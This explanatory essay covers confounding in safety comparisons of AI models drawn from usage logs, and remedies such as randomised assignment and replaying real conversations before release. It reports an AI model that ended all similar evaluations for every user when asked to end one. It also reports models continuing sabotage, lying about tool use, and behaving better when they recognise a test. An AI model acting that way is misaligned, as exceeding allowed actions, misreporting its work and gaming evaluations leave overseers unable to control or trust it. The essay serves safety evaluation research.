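The table applies these percentages to Models A and B from the earlier example. Model A stands in for Opus, and there are equal numbers of hard and easy tasks.

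| How the work divides | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both models get the same mix | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| A gets 55% of hard tasks and 45% of easy ones | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| A gets 34% of hard tasks and 12% of easy ones | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| A gets 54% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones | 8.6% | 6.4% |

In the third row, A loses its whole advantage even though B does most of the hard tasks. A gets so few easy tasks that hard ones still make up 74% of its work, compared with 43% of B's. But A fails ten times as often on hard tasks as on easy ones, and failure rates for coding and tutoring are unlikely to differ that much.

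### Wages and task length as measures of difficulty

A wage is only a rough measure of task difficulty. It covers a whole occupation, which includes both easy and hard tasks, and it also depends on other factors, such as how many people are licensed to do the job. Companies that pay high wages may also care less about the price of Opus and so choose it more often, even for easy work.

Anthropic's June data allow a partial check, because they include the number of tokens (units of text) that each conversation used. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used only about a twentieth as many. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because Opus tends to use more of them than other models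 and Anthropic did not adjust the counts for which model answered.

The length of a task is probably a better guide. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person working alone and judge whether it had succeeded. In the API data from November 2025, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The rate fell much more slowly in chat.

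Harder work goes to stronger models and fails more often, so difficulty confounds comparisons of task failure. The effect is smaller than in the invented example. Appel and colleagues found that Claude failed on 39% of software development requests and 22% of requests for help with everyday life. Suppose Claude Code handled only software development and chat handled only everyday requests, in equal amounts, and Opus's share of each was the same as in June. A model in Opus's position would have to fail about 24% less often than its rival on both kinds of work to match the rival's overall failure rate. Confounding of that size could hide a moderate advantage but not a very large one.

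### People bring tasks that they expect to work

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, while users choose what to attempt. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about two hours. The 50% point was 3.5 hours in the API data and about 19 hours in chat, though the chat figure is extrapolated from a fitted line. One explanation from Anthropic (2026) is that users bring tasks they are "more confident will work". Chat users can also break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way.

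If users don't submit tasks they expect the model to fail, the long tasks in the log are easier than long tasks in general, and the log understates how much difficulty matters. The log can also hide progress, because users may give a better model a harder version of the same task. Appel and colleagues warn that for this reason a stronger model might not show a higher success rate in their data. They give debugging as an example of a broad task, since it covers both a small fix to one function and an overhaul of a whole code base. Two models compared on "debugging" may therefore have been given work of different difficulty.

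Across 117 countries, Claude succeeded less often where people's prompts took more years of schooling to understand. Across US states, it succeeded more often where prompts took more schooling, but that link was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors. Appel and colleagues suggest that people in highly educated countries attempt harder tasks, which may explain the country result. Someone who saw only the country figures might conclude that education makes people worse at using Claude.

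### A worked adjustment: new and experienced users

The March edition gives a real example of adjusting for the kind of task, although it compares users instead of models. Anthropic defined experienced users as those who had signed up at least six months earlier. Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than other people's, again as judged by Claude.

The researchers then compared the two groups within narrow task categories, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, and combined the results. The gap shrank to about 3 points. It grew to about 4 points when they also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

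| Comparison | Advantage of experienced users |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | About 5 points |
| Within the same kind of task | About 3 points |
| Also adjusted for model, country and purpose | About 4 points |

The drop from 5 to 3 means that experienced users brought kinds of task that were more likely to succeed. This is a little surprising because they also had fewer personal conversations and wrote prompts that took more schooling to understand, both of which usually go with lower success. Measures of difficulty that each look sensible can evidently give conflicting results.

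Whether the adjusted figure is better depends on why experienced users choose different tasks. If experience teaches people which tasks suit Claude, their choice of task is a mediator, and the unadjusted 5 points includes a real benefit of experience. If the early users were programmers whose work already suited Claude, the choice of task is a confounder and the adjustment is right. The same uncertainty applies to the choice of model, since people may also get better at choosing models with practice.

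Adjusting for task or country does not correct for users who stopped using Claude. Suppose half of all new users have work that succeeds 80% of the time and half have work that succeeds 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. After six months, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second are still using Claude. The remaining users have an average success rate of 73.3%, so experienced users appear 3.3 points better even though nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship bias. Since the gap in this example is about as large as the 4 points actually observed, I would not treat those 4 points as evidence that practice makes people better at using AI.

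### The same tasks in chat and through the API

Deployment context can also distort a comparison. In November 2025, Claude succeeded in 67% of chat conversations and 49% of API records. People use chat and the API for different work, so this gap alone is weak evidence about the effect of context.

An analysis of Anthropic's public data for February 2026 therefore compared 258 O*NET tasks that appear in both the chat and API records. Chat had the higher success rate on 85% of them, and its average lead was 16 points. The analyst attributed this to human involvement. On the shared tasks, 56% of API interactions were "directive", meaning that the user handed over the task and accepted the result, compared with 29% in chat. Tasks with more directive use in the API tended to have worse results there, but the correlation was only about 0.26 in magnitude, which corresponds to 7% of the variation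 between tasks.

The analyst accepts that difficulty may explain the pattern: if the tasks that API users hand over are also harder or more vaguely described, that could produce both the hands-off style and the failures. Matching on the O*NET task only partly solves this problem because the labels are so broad. The analyst would want to see the same user attempt the same task both ways, with someone other than Claude judging the result. The 258 tasks are also not a random sample of the 1,416 that the two products share.

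A difference in what gets recorded may matter even more. A chat record contains the whole conversation, while an API record contains one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job. Claude may mark the fourth step of a ten-step job as unsuccessful because the job is unfinished, even if the job later succeeds. The analysis also treats the two products as running the same model, but users choose Opus at different rates in each. The 16-point difference is therefore a poor estimate of how much human involvement helps.

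Anthropic's June data give firmer evidence that the product changes how people supervise a model. Claude rated how much freedom it had in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when they wanted the same kind of output. For example, the typical blog post took 13 exchanges in chat and Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations with Sonnet alone, so the choice of model does not explain most of it.

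Suppose an analyst counts deleted files per session and finds more with Opus than with Sonnet. Many of the Opus sessions will be coding jobs that ran with little supervision, and many of the Sonnet sessions will be chats with no files at risk. Comparing the models only within Claude Code would remove much of that difference, though Opus might still get the harder coding jobs.

### An agent tool that trailed overall and led on the same model

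Sessions in a usage log can differ in several layers of software at once. *Confounded Experiments in Agent Evaluation* (Bob, 2026) describes a project that ran thousands of unsupervised work sessions with two agent tools, or harnesses, called Claude Code and gptme. A harness lets a language model run commands and edit files. An AI judge graded each session from 0 to 1. The table gives the average grades, with the number of sessions in brackets.

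| Tool | Opus | Sonnet | Cheaper models | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.650 (1,249) | 0.555 (738) | None | 0.615 |
| gptme | None | 0.588 (241) | 0.543 (786) | 0.553 |

Claude Code led gptme by about 6 points overall, but gptme led by 3.3 points when both tools ran Sonnet. The underlying model confounds the overall comparison because Claude Code ran Opus in 63% of its sessions, based on the table's counts (the figure in Bob's text is almost 35%), while gptme ran mostly cheap models to save money.

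The reversal is based only on the 979 Sonnet sessions, out of 3,014 in total, because Sonnet is the only model for which both tools have a record. These data can't show whether gptme would also lead with Opus. Bob gives no margin of error for the 3.3 points and did not adjust for task difficulty within the Sonnet sessions. The grades measure the quality of the work, not its safety. They come from one project's records, and Bob's project had spent months tuning gptme, the tool that gained from the adjustment.

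The judge may also have been biased. Bob found that it cited a lack of commercial value in 69% of gptme's low-graded sessions and 10% of Claude Code's high-graded ones, but low-graded sessions would draw more criticism whichever tool did the work. A fair check would compare sessions with similar grades, or have people regrade the same kinds of work from both tools.

### When software chooses the model

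Bob's project used a program to choose between the two tools. The program kept a range of plausible average grades for each tool, drew a random value from each range and used the tool with the higher draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, gradually gives more work to whichever option seems better. Because the program did not account for the underlying model, it sent most of the work to Claude Code. To fix this, Bob kept a separate record for each combination of tool and model, but the program was not yet using those records when Bob described the problem.

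Routers that send hard prompts to strong models create the same imbalance as human choice, but evaluators can correct for it more easily because the company knows the routing rule. If a router chooses between two models using only its own difficulty score and some randomness, adjusting for that score removes the confounding the router introduced. This works even if the score measures difficulty badly, because nothing else affected the choice. It stops working if users can override the router, or if a fixed cut-off sends all prompts with the same score to the same model.

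Routing can also make the stronger model look safer. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic was worried enough about biological misuse that it redirected a broad range of biology questions from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8. Suppose users send each model 10,000 biology questions, of which 500 are suspicious, and both models give a harmful answer to 0.1% of ordinary questions and 5% of suspicious ones. With no routing, each has a failure rate of 0.35%. If all of Fable's suspicious questions go to Opus, Fable's rate falls to 0.1% and Opus's rises to 0.57%. Opus then looks more than five times as dangerous as Fable, even though the two models are equally safe.

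A log therefore needs to record both the model the user selected and the model that answered. If it records only the selected model, an analyst would blame or credit Fable for answers Opus wrote.

### A better-behaved model with riskier work

The closest real case to Model A is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes it as apparently the company's "best-aligned" model so far, and also as more capable and used more autonomously than any before it. The report rates the overall risk of harmful autonomous actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

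Anthropic reported that attempts to misuse Claude Mythos Preview in adversarial tests succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Yet staff saw a few dozen significant incidents while using Mythos Preview inside the company, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, when a researcher asked one of these versions to end a single evaluation, it ended all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic attributed the risk to the model's greater capabilities and the new uses they made possible, rather than to worse alignment.

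Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountain guide, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Such a guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the better guide for harder climbs.

This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic has not tested it with an adjusted comparison. It did not publish incident rates for the two models on similar work, so readers cannot check how much of the difference comes from the work. The tests may also have missed a fault in the model. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated tests were poor at imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. It said the model did better than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated its tendencies. But the system card also describes an external test that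 seems to contradict this. When testers started the model partway through an act of sabotage, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

### No published reversal of a safety ranking

No published log study seems to show that adjusting for difficulty or context reverses a safety ranking of language models. The nearest studies measure how often software projects accept changes from coding agents. Pinna and colleagues found that the agent with the highest acceptance rate varied by type of work. Claude Code ranked first on documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), and Cursor ranked first on bug fixes (80.4%). But *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* reports an acceptance rate above 80% for Codex on both features and fixes, so the ranking depends on the sample even within one kind of task.

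When the work was done also matters. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's acceptance rate rose by 0.77% a week over 32 weeks, while the other agents' rates stayed largely stable. If that means percentage points, the total gain was about 25 points. An analyst who compared Devin's early work with a rival's later work would be judging an outdated version of Devin.

Anthropic's public data are badly suited to filling the gap. In their analysis by country, Appel and colleagues left out conversations that Anthropic had flagged as possible safety violations, which a safety study would need. To protect privacy, they also removed any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. A similar rule would hide most rare incidents if an analyst divided them by model and task.

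A developer with the full logs could make a better comparison. Before any adjustment for difficulty, it would need about 47,000 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between incident rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and Anthropic already samples a million conversations at a time. Recording why each task went to the model that did it is harder, but the evaluator doesn't need that record if they assign tasks at random or replay the same tasks through both models.

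## Replaying and randomising: comparisons that remove confounding by design

A company can assign tasks to AI models at random, or replay a stored task through several models and compare the results. Both methods give the models comparable work, as a benchmark does, but with real tasks. Researchers studying smoking can't do the equivalent, because they can't order a random half of a town's teenagers to smoke for forty years or rerun one person's life without cigarettes.

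### Assigning models by chance

Suppose the company in the Model A and Model B example tosses a coin to decide which model gets each of its 2,000 tasks. Both models will get about the same mix of easy and hard tasks, so their crude failure rates should come close to the standardised ones, 5.5% for A and 8.5% for B. Unlike weighting and standardisation, random assignment also balances causes of failure that nobody recorded, such as hostile users, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of tasks grows.

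The experiment sends some hard tasks to the worse model, so the company should expect 12 more failures than under its old arrangement. If it then gives every task to A because of the result, it should avoid 18 failures in every 2,000 tasks.

A company might reasonably refuse to assign models at random to conversations with people in acute distress. It could exclude those conversations and randomise a tenth of the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5.5% and 8.5%, it would need about 1,130 randomised tasks per model. For two models, that means about 22,600 eligible tasks if it randomises one in ten.

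A randomised comparison can assign models by message or by user. If the model is chosen at random for each message, each model continues conversations that the other partly wrote. Randomly assigning each user to one model for several weeks avoids this, but users may then change what they ask, and the result will include the effect of that change.

Chatbot replies are already partly random, so the same message can get different answers. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, use this randomness to measure how a feature of the replies, such as friendliness, affects users. For each reply a user sees, the system also records one it could have shown and the relative probability of the two. Within that pair, only chance decided which reply the user saw, so the user's hidden traits cannot bias a properly weighted comparison. The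 method compares kinds of reply, not models, but a system that chose between models partly at random could produce similar data if it recorded the probabilities.

### Combining a trial, a replay and a log

Randomised trials disrupt users, so they tend to be small, while usage logs are large but confounded. Jin and Syrgkanis study how to combine the two with replay. Their causal diagram has five variables: the context (the prompt and anything else the model receives), a hidden user state such as experience or taste, the model, its reply, and the outcome. The context and the hidden state both influence which model the user picks. The model and the context determine the reply, apart from the model's own randomness. The outcome depends on the context, the reply and the hidden state. The hidden state is a confounder because it affects both the choice of model and the outcome.

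The log has many outcomes, but users chose which models they used. The trial assigned models at random, but it has few outcomes. A replay can show what any model would write in any stored context, but not how a user would react.

In an invented example, many people ask how to free up disk space. In replays of their requests, 10% of a careful model's answers suggest a command that could delete the user's files, compared with 20% of a careless model's. After getting that command, 50% of beginners lose files, but only 10% of experts do, because experts usually spot the danger. Half of all users are beginners, but they make up 80% of the careful model's users and 20% of the careless model's.

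| | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies containing the risky command | 10% | 20% |
| Users who lose files after that reply, in the log | 42% | 18% |
| Users who lose files after that reply, in the trial | 30% | 30% |
| Failure rate according to the log | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Failure rate from the trial and replay | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The careful model looks worse in the log, even though every user asked the same question. Comparing only identical replies to identical prompts doesn't help, because the rates of 42% and 18% already come from that comparison. The cause is the users' experience, which isn't recorded in the text.

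Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the trial and the replay together are enough to find each model's value, which is the average outcome if everyone used that model. For model *a* in context *x*, the value is

q(*x*, *a*) = sum over replies *m* of P(*m* | *x*, *a*) × r(*x*, *m*)

Here P is how often the model writes reply *m* when replayed, and r is the average outcome in the trial when users with that context received that reply. The trial assigns models at random, and the reply depends only on the model and the context. The users who receive a given reply are therefore representative of everyone with that context, so r is also the average outcome we would expect if all of them received it. Multiplying each r by P and summing over replies gives the model's value in that context, and averaging over contexts gives its overall value, without using the log.

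The theorem needs five assumptions:

- Chance alone assigns models in the trial.
- A replayed model writes what it would have written in real use, and its replies stay within the range that the trial covered.
- The same reply to the same user has the same outcome in the log, the trial and later use.
- The hidden user state doesn't affect the reply once the context and model are fixed. This fails in long conversations, where an expert's follow-up questions change what the model writes next.
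- The trial's contexts come from the population that the evaluator cares about.

The theorem covers only models that took part in the trial, and the trial alone already gives an unbiased overall comparison of those models. Replay adds precision and detail. An evaluator can learn how users react from a few hundred scored replies, then apply that to many thousands of replayed ones and estimate which model suits each context.

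A log can add precision too. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on 48 news articles and 20 summarisation systems, with an AI judge scoring the summaries. They measured how much score, on a scale from 0 to 1, an evaluator would lose per article by following each method's recommendation instead of picking the best system:

| Logged records | Trial records | Loss using the trial only | Loss using the best method with the log |
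|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when the trial had 20 records but made no useful difference when it had 200. Even the benefit at 20 is uncertain, because chance probably produced a change about as large in the trial-only method, which ignores the log but still went from 0.0170 to 0.0140. A method that used only the log did almost as well as the best one, so confounding did little damage in this benchmark, which makes it a weak test of the danger the theorem addresses.

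In a second test, on software patches, the best way to use the log depended on how the patches were scored. When the score rewarded features such as small size and ignored whether the patch worked, the best method used the log only to choose which features to look at, and took all its outcomes from the trial. When the score depended mainly on whether the patch fixed the bug, that method did much worse than methods that used the logged outcomes.

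Jin and Syrgkanis built both the logs and the trials by sampling from stored outputs, and they added the confounding artificially. Neither of their tests measured safety. They conclude that a company would still need a live randomised trial before relying on any of these methods.

### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has used replay on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next reply. Another AI model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to see whether the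 forecast was right.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dated August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly before release. They revised them in April 2026 after making the replay more realistic. People were already using GPT-5.4 by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The table gives five of the 20 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

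| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the models studied, so a true rate of 10 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, but the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

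Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods, including OpenAI's usual safety tests, which contain prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least 1.5 times between models, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7. Three of the six misses by the usual tests were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts. Over all 27 comparisons, the results were closer, with replay correct in 20 and the usual tests in 16. Replay also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates in six of nine categories. That result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers do not treat it as confirmatory because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

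The other method was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Replay did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, so the study's main hypothesis failed. Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. I find this less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast of no change must be wrong in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

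### How much the mix of conversations mattered

A developer who compares two models' failure rates in use is comparing them on different conversations. Williams and colleagues measured how much this mattered for GPT-5.4 by replaying it on conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2 and on conversations begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the software were the same in both replays, so any gap in failure rates beyond chance had to come from the conversations. The largest gap in any category was a factor of about 2.5. That is enough to reverse a close comparison, and it is larger than the gap in the invented example, where A's crude failure rate is 1.78 times B's.

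A bigger source of error was the replay software, which did not work exactly like the live product. This difference caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Comparing a replayed model with a live one is therefore risky, even when the conversations match. Replaying both models in the same software is safer, because some of the errors may cancel. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, against real rates of 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates were much too low, but the errors did not fully cancel, and GPT-5.4 had the slightly lower simulated rate even though its real rate was higher.

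Rates for the same model also varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between successive models. Updates to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this. Whatever the cause, figures from different months are a poor basis for ranking two models.

### Public conversations and models from other companies

Only developers have recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent OpenAI data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

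Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours that involve tools and long tasks as for other behaviours. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Public conversations make it possible to compare models from competing companies, which don't share their users' data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. They suggest that the WildChat results may reflect a general tendency towards safety, or that common faults such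 as made-up facts may drive both rankings. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the order, but that doesn't rule out this bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its measured risk falls but its failure rate in use does not. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% when it doesn't, while a second model misbehaves in 5% of cases regardless. If the first model recognises 99% of benchmark prompts as tests, it scores about 2% and looks safer than the second. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is 9.6%, nearly twice the second model's. Giving both models identical prompts does not prevent this misranking.

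Williams and colleagues compared signs of test recognition in GPT-5.2's real conversations, its replayed ones and a set of ordinary benchmarks:

| | Real use | Replay | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a test when GPT-5.2 is asked to classify it | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76.0% |

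Replay looks much more like real use than like a benchmark on all three measures, but the top row overstates the problem with benchmarks. For that row, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it was a test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The row therefore measures how recognisable the material is, not whether the model noticed the test while working. The other two rows record what the model itself wrote in its reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

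How much recognition changes behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks, in single replies and while they control a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but an obviously dangerous request could both look like a test and be easier to refuse, in which case the danger confounds the comparison. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

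Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, altering the model's internal sense of being tested changed its behaviour, but the size and even direction of the effect differed between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The same paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

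The effect can go either way, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every benchmark score. Replay avoids most of the problem by removing the clues, as long as the surrounding software also looks real.

### Long conversations and live systems

Deployment Simulation replaces only one reply. The earlier conversation stays fixed, including the old model's answers, which partly shaped it. If a new model would have calmed an angry user in its second reply, a replay that starts at the sixth leaves out that part of the model's effect, much as adjusting for administrator rights did in the earlier example. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. Those forecasts concerned ordinary chats, so the result may not apply to conversations that develop over hours or days.

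Agents are harder to replay because they act on files, websites and accounts that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then tried to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, where 50% would mean that the judge could only guess.

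On these sessions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Both models faced the same jobs, so harder work cannot explain the difference. But the original sessions came from GPT-5.4, so the imitated responses may have been less realistic when GPT-5.5 took different actions. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misbehaviour from simulated internal coding sessions.

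Other companies use such simulations for screening rather than forecasting. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents. In the simulations, tools that would change a customer's records return invented responses in the correct format. The bank uses these tests to reject faulty versions and bases its deployment decisions on live results.

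### New users' requests, rare failures and private data

Replay shows how a new model would handle the old model's work. Judging by the usage logs, a more capable model may also attract harder or riskier requests, which replay misses because the stored conversations don't contain them. The 2.5-fold gap between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations comes from two fairly similar models a few months apart. A model newly able to run a company's accounts might produce a much larger gap. To measure the effect of such a shift, a developer needs a trial that gives the new model to a random group of users and records what happens over several weeks.

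Rare failures are hard to measure with either replay or a randomised trial. Distinguishing a failure rate of 20 per 100,000 from a rate of 10 per 100,000 takes about 235,000 conversations per model, which is feasible for replay but very large for a trial. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Evaluators can replay more of the conversations that look dangerous and give each one less weight in the total, but this works only if they can guess which kinds of conversation lead to failures. Staged attacks are therefore still needed to test for the worst harms.

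Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI's study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, the API and any chat with an attached file, so the published rates don't cover some of the settings where mistakes could do the most harm. The graders also read the models' private reasoning, which outside evaluators generally cannot see. With WildChat, hiding that reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.
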